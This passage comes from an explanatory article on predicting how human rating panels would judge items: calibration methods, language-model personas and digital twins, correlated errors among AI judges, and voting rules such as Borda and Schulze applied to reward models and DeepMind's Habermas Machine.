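| Dirichlet calibration, which can also shift predictions between ratings | 0.377 |
| Steering, which adds a learned correction inside the model | 0.352 |
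| Fine-tuning | 0.338 |

Temperature scaling worked much less well here than in the Google study. It can flatten a forecast but can't move its peak, so it can't correct a judge that mostly gives 3s when people mostly give 5s. Dirichlet calibration can move the peak, and it achieved over 80% of fine-tuning's improvement without changing the model. But all these corrections need human ratings on the criterion being judged, and Lyu and colleagues report that steering transferred poorly from one benchmark to another.

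Many human datasets have only a few votes per item, so the observed split is a rough training target. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) allows for this by training the model on the distribution it fits worst among those close to the observed one.

### What a vote share leaves out

A vote share doesn't identify the dissenters or show whether the same people dissent each time. A 70% share for option A could come from a population in which everyone is undecided and picks A 70% of the time.

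Nor can a vote share show what a differently composed panel would decide. Suppose a pool is half group X and half group Y, and 60% of it prefers A. The groups may agree with each other or be far apart:

| | Group X | Group Y | Whole pool | Panel that is three-quarters Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups agree | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Groups differ | 90% | 30% | 60% | 45% |

A model that has learned only the pool's share predicts 0.60 in both cases, even though the new panel in the second case would lean towards B. If the data record which group each vote came from, a developer can predict a share for each group and weight the shares by the new panel's makeup. This doesn't help with seats defined by a characteristic the data don't record.

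In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) try to recover some variety in judgements from vote shares alone. They train several reward models, each of which votes for the answer it scores higher, and weight them so that their combined vote matches the human split. They train each new model mainly on the error left by the earlier ones. On held-out prompts, a combination of two to four models matched the split better than any single model that puts all its weight on one answer. This is a weak comparison, because a single model can instead output a probability such as 0.7.

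The reward models also can't be read as descriptions of real factions. Infinitely many mixtures of people produce the same vote shares, as Halpern and colleagues point out, so no method can work out the true mixture from the shares alone. The shares may not even show how many people favour each of three answers. Suppose people split 50/50 on every pair drawn from A, B and C. Half of them might rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's favourite. Or all six rankings might be equally common, so that B is the favourite of a third of people. A developer would have to ask people to rank all three answers to find out which.

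## Using language models in place of panel members

The rater models described so far learn from labels. A developer can instead describe a person to a general-purpose language model and ask how that person would answer. This is cheap and works for questions nobody has labelled yet, but the model's answers may not resemble those of real people.

### What goes into a simulated seat

Suppose one seat on a panel that rates offensive comments belongs to a 34-year-old woman with a college degree. There are four common ways to fill it:

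| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | Her age, gender and education, then the comment and the rating scale | A probability for each rating |
| Past judgements | Ratings or survey answers she has already given, then the comment | Her predicted rating |
| Interview | A transcript of her talking about her life and views, then the comment | Her predicted rating |
| Survey training | A group she belongs to, then the question, given to a model trained on survey results | The share of that group giving each answer |

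Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give an example of a demographic prompt. A Reddit comment criticised old male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women had rated it from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The table compares their ratings with the probabilities from Llama 70B, a Meta model:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
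|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Model with a man's profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Model with a woman's profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Model with no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The prediction is fairly close for men, but it shows women as nearly unanimous when the real women used both ends of the scale. Four people are too few to judge the model on, but the same problem appears in much larger tests.

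The developer still has to turn these probabilities into votes. If 60% of a group prefers answer A and twelve seats share that group's profile, picking the likelier answer for each seat gives a 12–0 vote, which removes all the disagreement even if the model predicted it perfectly. Drawing each vote at random, with a 60% chance of A, gives A about seven votes on average.

### Simulating people who can check the answers

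In the best-known test, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. An early version of the study reported that simulations of the participants predicted their first answers 85% as accurately as their own second answers did.

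The researchers revised the study in November 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5 and adding more comparisons. The table shows how often each method matched a participant's first answer:

| Prediction based on | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
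| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic prompts were barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews helped a lot, and most of the benefit remained when the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript (67.1%). But richer information did not help predict choices in games played for real money. The average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with all the information, compared with 0.28 for always guessing the average choice.

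*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a test of "digital twins", simulations of particular people, in this case built from their answers to over 500 questions. Earlier work had reported that these twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as people's own repeat answers, but had not compared them with simpler simulations. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

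| Information in the prompt | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale. Giving the twins hundreds of answers made them slightly better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but barely improved their accuracy in predicting each person's answers.

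The difference in questions is probably a bigger reason for the conflict between the two studies than the difference in models, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and still got modest results. The General Social Survey asks about lasting attitudes to subjects such as religion and politics, which people also discuss in interviews. Park and colleagues estimate that the interview transcripts directly answered about one in ten of the scored questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for a panel that judges comments or chatbot answers, because such a panel faces new material each time, as the participants in their studies did.

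A simulation can also approximate a panel's overall distribution of answers without accurately predicting individual members' answers. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, simulated 500 members of a Dutch survey panel and compared the predictions with the members' later answers. Without personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers. Adding a profile and relevant past answers raised this only to 53.1%, but cut the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers from 0.530 to 0.306.

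Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use a thought experiment to explain the difference between predicting a distribution and predicting individuals. If someone shuffled a set of perfect predictions among the people they describe, the distribution would stay exactly right, but the predictions would contain no information about any individual. Shuffled predictions would be good enough for a panel drawn at random from the whole population but useless for a panel of specific people.

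### Training on survey results

Survey-trained models predict the answers of groups rather than individuals. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center. Each example paired a question and a group, such as people living in the southern US, with the share of that group who had chosen each answer. Training penalised the model most for giving a low probability to an answer that many people had chosen.

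The researchers then tested the models on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. For Llama 3 70B, the average distance from the real answer distributions was 0.160 with a demographic prompt and 0.096 after training. Assuming every answer was equally popular gave 0.208, and comparing one sample of real respondents with another gave 0.033. Training therefore closed about half of the gap between the prompted model and a second sample of real respondents.

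*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports a model trained on far more data, over 12 million group results from about 40 countries. Imam founded the company that sells the model. It starts from the national result for a question and predicts how each group differs from it. On 278 held-out questions, an average of 4.5% of a group's predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. The figure was 5.6% when the national result was used for every group, and 5.1% for a statistical model that added each group's usual difference from it. On a separate set of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 did better without this training, with 3.3% compared with 4.7% for Imam's model.

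These errors look small partly because the model already has the national answer. A developer who wants to know how a panel would judge a new comment has no such figure and would first have to collect votes from the general population.

Imam also tested a safeguard on an earlier version. The safeguard uses half of a survey's questions to learn when the model's adjustments help, and otherwise falls back on the national result. On a transport survey where the adjustments made predictions worse, it fell back 98% of the time and avoided the loss in accuracy. But it requires real answers to half of the survey's questions.

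### Too little variation

Simulated people disagree with each other less than real people do. In Peng and colleagues' data, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the humans' answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave with no personal information (an average gap of 0.175) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). A panel of such twins would be unanimous too often, and its vote shares would understate disagreement on divisive items.

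Better information about each person reduces this problem. In the revised interview study, the spread of answers was 70% of the human level with demographic prompts and 87% with interviews and surveys combined. Longer demographic descriptions seem to help much less. *More Is Not More*, a 2026 study of opinion diversity, found that about 60 extra words of demographic detail added almost nothing, and that adding personas widened the range of opinions more than adding detail to existing ones.

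Developers can also make a simulated panel too diverse. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) grouped people's survey responses into five clusters per topic and turned each cluster into a persona. This raised the diversity of the simulated group's starting opinions from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level of 18.8. During discussion, the simulated participants moved closer together mainly in which considerations they accepted, while human participants did so mainly in which policies they preferred.

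### Stereotypes in place of members' views

A demographic prompt may produce what outsiders expect a group to think. To test for this, Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 models with real raters on three tasks. They measured how far each group's average rating was from everyone's, and how far the models' ratings moved when the prompt named that group. These are some of the results for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, on a scale from 0 to 1:

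| Group and task | Real difference | Shift caused by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black raters, showed one for women that real raters did not, and reversed it for Asian raters. Even without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. On offensiveness, asking an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person made its ratings less like those of real Black raters than giving it no profile. Combining "woman" and "Black" reduced agreement with real raters more than any other profile. A developer who adds model-filled seats to represent people targeted by abuse could therefore represent them worse.

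Profiles did bring base models, which have not had instruction training, closer to every group's ratings. This isn't a good solution, though, because base models started out further from human raters and improved mainly because the prompts lowered their ratings overall, not because they captured how the groups differed. Larger models were no better at using profiles.

Personal information can also make simulations answer more like the person than like their demographic group, though it doesn't always. In the revised interview study, simulations given both interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a demographic prediction. Simulations based on a short self-written description agreed with the demographic prediction 15.6 points more often than with the person. Peng and colleagues' twins had hundreds of personal answers to draw on, but their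 answers were still closer to those of demographics-only simulations than to those of the real people.

### Errors that every simulated member shares

When one model plays every member of a panel, its biases affect all the votes, so adding more simulated members doesn't cancel them out. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more trusting of others, more accepting of algorithms in hiring, and better informed about matters such as hidden fees than the people they simulated.

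Suppose 60% of a population prefers answer A, but a language model estimates 45%. A real panel of 101 people would choose A about 98% of the time. A panel of 101 simulated members, each voting for A with probability 0.45, would choose it about 16% of the time. Adding more simulated members would make the wrong verdict more likely.

The twins' shared error limits what any number of them can contribute. On average, their mean answer was 0.352 standard deviations from the human mean. The mean of n randomly chosen people is typically 1/√n standard deviations from it, which equals 0.352 when n is about 8, so thousands of twins estimated the average answer about as well as eight people would.

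A small human sample can correct an error that the twins share. If twins rate a hiring algorithm 5.0 on average, and the people in the sample rate it 0.4 lower than their own twins do, the corrected estimate is 4.6. But this estimate is only as precise as one from the human sample alone, unless the twins also predict which people will give high or low ratings. If r is the correlation between people's ratings and their twins' ratings, the twins can reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction of at most r², however many twins there are. With r = 0.20 that is 4%, so 100 people with twins give, at best, about the same precision as 104 without. Wang and colleagues found that human samples reduced the twins' average error but often gave no stable gain in precision.

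Training a model removes more of the distortion than prompting does, but it requires already having a real panel's answers to the questions being predicted. Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the questions it had to predict. The model reached 75.2% accuracy. Across eight measures of distortion, it removed a median of 69% of the gap between demographic simulations and people, compared with 53.5% for prompting with interviews and surveys. Training did not fix the unrealistic choices in the money games.

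### Panels of AI judges

Developers who build a panel of language models usually pick models from different companies and don't assign them anyone's point of view. They normally want a more reliable score than one model can give. The simplest ways to combine the models' judgements are to take a majority vote or average the scores.

More elaborate methods give some judges more weight. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, train a separate model for each AI judge to predict whether its score for a particular text will be close to a human expert's. The system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores accordingly. If three judges give scores of 4, 5 and 2 and have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the result is

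(0.9 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 4.0

compared with a plain average of 3.7. The researchers found that this matched expert rankings better than fixed panels did.

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) addresses a different risk, that one faulty judge will distort a plain average. Its method limits the influence of extreme scores and can tolerate faults in up to half the judges. This makes sense if the outlier is faulty, but in a panel meant to represent people, the outlier may be the only member that gives a minority's view.

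Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence of how people would vote, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models on 1,000 questions from ChaosNLI. All nine agreed on 319 questions, but their answer differed from the human majority's on 9.1% of these. If the models had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

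*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* measured how well the votes of a panel of language models reproduce the split among human votes. On three sets of questions, 32 models did about as well as two to four randomly chosen people, and adding more models like them would barely have helped. In small panels, replacing one or two accurate but redundant models with less accurate ones that made different errors brought the votes closer to the human split. The new panels also matched the majority slightly more often.

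A unanimous verdict from language models may reveal little about how a human jury would divide. The University of North Carolina School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok discussed a robbery case based on a real one. All three voted to acquit, though ChatGPT had leaned towards conviction before the discussion. In the real case, a judge convicted the defendant, and an appeals court upheld the decision. One trial can't show which verdict was right, and the human decision came from a judge, not a jury.

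### Combining judges to match a set of personas

Some systems combine AI judges but aim to reproduce a range of viewpoints. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) builds personas from evidence about users, has them discuss a software interface, and keeps each persona's rating alongside the pooled score. This method tracked human judgements more closely than a single AI judge did. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), however, AI judges of search results mostly gave similar ratings with and without personas, and the personas did not consistently bring their ratings closer to people's.

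A developer can also learn from data how to combine the scores of several AI judges. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used ten AI judges to each score one quality of a chatbot's answer, such as truthfulness or clarity. A small neural network learned to convert the ten scores into the rating that a persona would give. For each answer, the researchers picked one of 14 personas at random, including a child, a professor and a chief executive.

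| Method | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35% |
| Average of ten judges, rescaled | 50% |
| Neural network | 58% |
| Neural network predicting the average of all 14 personas | 69% |

The last row is higher partly because averaging removes the differences between personas from the target. The network can't predict those differences because its input doesn't identify which persona gave a rating. Accuracy also varied by persona, with a similar model explaining 69% of the variation in the student persona's ratings but only 44% in the child's.

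All 14 personas were prompts to a language model, so these figures measure how well some AI judges predict another AI's ratings. If trained on a real panel's ratings, the same network could predict human judgements from AI scores. It would still miss anything the panel cared about that none of the ten judges measured.

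## Combining predicted votes into one verdict

Rater models, vote-share models and language models can all predict votes, but someone has to choose the aggregation rule that turns those votes into a verdict. Two reasonable rules can give opposite verdicts even if every prediction is correct.

### Five rules applied to the same votes

Suppose a model predicts how seven people would rate a comment on the toxicity scale from 0 to 4, and how likely each of them is to call it toxic:

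| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Chance of voting "toxic" | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 65% | 90% | 95% |

A predicted rating above 1 counts as a vote for "toxic", and so does a panel average above 1. One of the rules also needs other panels that fit the same description, so suppose four such panels have mean ratings of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1.

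| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 of 7 votes for "toxic" | Not toxic |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 3 votes, with 5 needed | Not toxic |
| Mean | 9.8 / 7 = 1.4 | Toxic |
| Confidence-weighted vote | The chances add up to 3.85 of 7 votes | Toxic |
| Median of the five panels' means | 0.9 | Not toxic |

A majority vote counts only which side of the threshold each rating falls on, so a large error often leaves the verdict unchanged, while a small error near the threshold can change it. If member 7 would really give a 1.5 instead of a 3.6, the count is still 4–3, but if member 4 would really give a 1.1, the verdict becomes "toxic".

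Under a supermajority rule, that error would not change the verdict, because two more votes would have to change. But the rule makes only one mistake less likely, wrongly calling a comment toxic, and it makes the opposite mistake more likely. If 60% of a population would call a comment toxic, a random panel of five has a 68% chance of at least three "toxic" votes but only a 34% chance of at least four. The rule suits decisions where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

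The mean takes into account how strongly people feel, and small independent errors tend to cancel out. But one very wrong prediction can decide the verdict. If member 7 would really give a 0.6, correcting the prediction lowers the mean from 1.4 to 0.97.

The confidence-weighted vote adds up the chances instead of rounding each one to a vote. It disagrees with the plain majority here because several of the "not toxic" predictions are uncertain, while two of the "toxic" ones are nearly certain. If the seven people vote independently, the chance that at least four say "toxic" is 62%. "Toxic" is therefore the better forecast of this panel's majority verdict, even though rounding gives 4–3 for "not toxic". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* likewise suggests considering a range of possible preferences for each person instead of a single best guess.

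This rule depends on good calibration, and it gives the least influence to the people the model has the least data on. If a model has few labels from a small group and predicts a probability near 50% for each member, their predicted votes barely affect the result.

In jury learning, Gordon and colleagues sample many panels and report the median panel's result. Suppose 70 people are eligible for seven seats and the model is badly wrong about one of them. That person sits on only about a tenth of the panels, so the error hardly changes the median. The method offers little protection against an error that affects most of the 70. Because the median describes a typical panel drawn from those eligible, it is the wrong rule for predicting what seven particular people would decide.

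### Why an average rater is not enough

Knowing how often raters choose answer A isn't enough to work out how often a panel would choose it, because the same overall rate can describe very different sets of items. If the rate is 60%, every item might have a 60% vote share for A, or half the items might have 90% and the other half 30%.

A majority of five picks A on 99.1% of the 90% items and 16.3% of the 30% items, which averages 58%. If every item has a 60% share, the figure is 68%. The gap widens as the panel grows:

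| Panel size | Every item at 60% | Half at 90%, half at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 58% |
| 11 | 75% | 54% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% |

A large panel almost always follows the majority of the population, and in the right-hand column that majority favours A on only half of the items. A developer therefore has to predict each item's vote share, apply the aggregation rule to each share, and only then average the results.

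### The Condorcet jury theorem and shared errors

The Condorcet jury theorem gives conditions under which a larger panel is more reliable. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is right, when members vote independently and each has the same probability of picking the right answer. If that probability is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with every two members added and approaches 100%. If it is below one half, the chance falls towards zero.

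A very large panel can approach 100% accuracy even if some members are better than others, as long as each one beats chance by some minimum margin. In a small panel, though, weaker members can outvote a better one. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example of five experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their majority vote is right 82% of the time, less often than the best expert alone.

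If the votes are independent, the most accurate rule weights each expert by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the expert's chance of being right. The weights here are about 0.41 for each of the three weakest experts, 0.85 for the next and 2.2 for the best, so the best expert outweighs the other four combined. Anyone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight. That makes sense for a faulty sensor, but on a question of taste it would count a dissenter's vote as a vote for the other side, as the reliability models described earlier do.

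The theorem fails when members make the same mistakes. Suppose A is the right answer to every item in the table above. The average member is right 60% of the time in both columns, but for half of the items in the right-hand column, most people give the wrong answer. Adding members makes the panel get those items wrong more often, so its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

Correlation measures this dependence. In the right-hand column, learning that one person voted for A raises the chance that the next person will from 60% to 75%, because the item is probably one of the 90% ones. The correlation between two votes is the variance of the vote shares divided by the variance of a single vote:

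0.3² / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.375

A standard formula from survey sampling converts this to an effective number of independent votes. For n votes with average correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five votes with a correlation of ρ = 0.375 are equivalent to 5/2.5 = 2 independent votes. Adding more votes at the same correlation never raises that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.7.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used this formula to reach its estimate for nine language models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The study also simulated judges who made the same kinds of errors on items of similar difficulty but voted independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best single member (71.8%). On another dataset, the real panel was 6.5 points worse than its best member. Weighting the judges by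 their accuracy or estimated error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap between the simulated and real panels.

Ten human votes on the same datasets were worth about four to six independent ones. That comparison may overstate how independent human votes are, because the study drew the ten votes at random from all the labels an item had received. Such votes are correlated only because some items are harder than others. A real panel of ten who shared a background or misread the same instruction would share other errors too.

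### Predicting a panel's accuracy

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, predicts a panel's accuracy from three measurements: its members' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the chance s that a member who is wrong gives the wrong answer others tend to give. Liu assumes that the chance of a correct answer varies between questions according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. A higher ρ means the questions vary more in difficulty.

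The formula for the chance that all M members give the same wrong answer shows how the measurements interact. With k = 1/ρ − 1, it multiplies s^M by

(1 − a)k / k × ((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1) × … × ((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)

Suppose three members are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, so that k = 3. The chance that all three are wrong is

0.9/3 × 1.9/4 × 2.9/5 = 0.083

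compared with 0.3³ = 0.027 if they were independent. If there are only two possible answers, they must all have picked the same wrong one. If there are many, and s is 0.5, the chance of a unanimous wrong answer falls to 0.083 × 0.5³, or about 1%.

With two possible answers, these assumptions imply that the majority vote of a three-member panel is right 74% of the time, compared with 78% if the members were independent. Even a very large panel is right only about 79% of the time, because most members are wrong about the remaining fifth of questions.

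Liu tested the method on panels of four language models answering seven sets of questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its predictions of the panels' accuracy were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The largest error was on a set of 30 competition problems, where the method predicted 53% accuracy and the panel got 43%. On one set of multiple-choice questions, all four models gave the same wrong answer 14% of the time, and no rule that uses only the votes could detect those errors.

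All the panels consisted of language models, so the results don't show how well the method works for people. A developer could apply the same arithmetic to human votes by replacing "is right" with "votes for A", but the average and correlation alone don't determine how often the panel picks A. In the example with 90% and 30% items, the average is 0.6 and the correlation is 0.375, and a very large panel picks A on half of the items, whereas under a Beta distribution with the same average and correlation it would pick A on 63%.

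### How a pooled reward model counts votes

Training one reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons applies an aggregation rule, though the developer may not realise it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

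In an election with three options, the Borda count gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. Suppose three people rank three chatbot answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total | Average share preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 20% |

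B wins, although 60% of the group prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these comparisons gives B a score 0.31 higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that reward models can reject an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, as the Borda count is known to do.

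B might still be a good choice, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on C, an answer almost nobody wants. Without C, A would win 3–2. The rule also rewards strategic ranking. If the three people who like A pretended that B was the worst, the totals would be six for A, five for C and four for B, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters could influence a chatbot this way.

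Borda counts also leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose including this information harms 80 students slightly, by 1 unit each, and helps 20 others greatly, by 20 units each. The total benefit is 400 units and the total harm is 80, so a mean of these values would favour including it. But 80% of comparisons go against it, so the reward model learns to score answers higher without it. Comparisons record only which answer a person prefers, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a related example, in which the option with the highest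 total value loses because it is never the top choice in any case.

One remedy is to train the reward model to output a range of scores for each answer and then choose answers by the low end of the range, which penalises answers that people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a mix of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When a user had tried to trick the chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time, while the best version using the low end of the range did so 13% of the time. Applied to a human panel, this rule would give dissenters something close to a veto, which could protect a minority from harm but could also block an answer that most people need.

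### Preferences that no single score can fit

Sometimes no set of scores matches the votes. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This happens if a third of people rank the answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. To match these votes, A's score would have to exceed B's by ln 2 (about 0.69), B's exceed C's by the same amount, and C's exceed A's, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts a 50% split on every pair.

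Dong and colleagues also examine how this problem depends on the features that a reward model extracts from each answer. If the features can't distinguish A from C, the model has to score them equally. More detailed features let the model score them differently but also reveal the cycle. Adding detail therefore reduces the error from answers the model can't tell apart, but it can increase the error from preferences that no single score can reconcile. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

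A model with more detailed features can give any scores that a simpler one could, so its best possible fit should be no worse. In the three-answer example, both models give equal scores. Its higher total error in the experiments may therefore come from limited data or imperfect training, and doesn't show that a less detailed model represents people better. A developer who keeps a separate reward model for each rater can represent the cycle correctly, but must still choose a voting rule to resolve it.

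### Panels that talk before deciding

All the rules so far combine votes that people cast alone. In a trial, jurors discuss the case and can change their minds, so a forecast of their first votes may not match their final ones. Suppose 60% of a population favours A, and every member of a five-person panel eventually joins whichever side had the initial majority. The panel still picks A 68% of the time, but every final vote is unanimous. Someone who trained a model on those final votes would badly underestimate how much people disagreed before the discussion.

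Real jurors influence each other but don't always give way. Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2019), in *Inferring models of opinion dynamics from aggregated jury data*, fitted several models of discussion to final votes and deliberation times from juries in different places and periods. In the model that fitted best, jurors persuade one another but grow more likely to keep their opinions over time. This can explain why hung juries deliberate for an unusually long time, and why deliberation time grows more slowly than the length of the trial.

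The researchers inferred this process from its outcomes, so a different process might produce similar votes and times. But if the model is right, a developer who wants to forecast a jury's verdict needs to know how easily jurors change their minds and how long they have to talk, as well as each juror's first opinion. Those two factors can determine whether an 8–4 split ends in agreement or deadlock.

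### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses predicted votes to help a group find a statement that its members can all support. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with small groups, typically of five people:

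1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that person's written opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to decide which statements the group sees.
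5. The members rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the members rank again.

The shortlist is based on predicted votes, and members then choose from it by casting real votes. This limits the harm from a wrong prediction, but members can't choose a statement left off the shortlist.

The voting rule has to handle nearly identical candidate statements. Suppose 60% of a group prefers one position, but the language model has written it in two slightly different ways. If everyone votes only for their favourite, the two versions might get 30% each and lose to a rival with 40%. Tessler and colleagues therefore chose a rule that similar statements can't distort like this. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives the Schulze method as an example. The method compares every pair of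 statements, and if a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, that statement wins. If majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of pairwise wins and judges each chain by its weakest win. It would choose A in the five-person example above, where the pooled reward model chose B.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those written by a group member who had been trained as a mediator and could earn a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but the researchers still found stronger endorsement for them after adjusting for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would outperform an experienced mediator.

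Participants also preferred revised statements to the originals about two-thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, groups ranked revisions that used their criticisms higher than revisions that did not, so participants did not prefer the revisions just because they came later.

Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a 4–1 split scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points after people used the system, but did not change among people who only read each other's opinions. A representative sample of 200 UK residents produced similar results.

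People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. In an analysis of the text, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the system's first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the system did not simply side with the majority. Participants' own opinions still moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

Most of these results concern the finished statements, and a statement can be popular even if the system mispredicted some people's rankings. But there is some evidence that the predictions matter. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The model that predicted rankings also did better than a larger, newer model that had not been trained on people's preferences for this task.

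### Objections to simulated agreement

Critics mostly question whether the system pursues the right goal. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the system's designers built it to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that it overvalues agreement, keeps participants apart, and limits them to writing and rating opinions. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a lasting disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. They also acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts, so it may repeat participants' mistakes.

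In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) accept that AI systems that summarise a group's views can help its members discover what they have in common, but warn against treating the output as a binding decision. Any method of summarising a group's views depends on its designers' choices, and another reasonable method could give a different answer, as the Borda count and the Schulze method do for the same five people.

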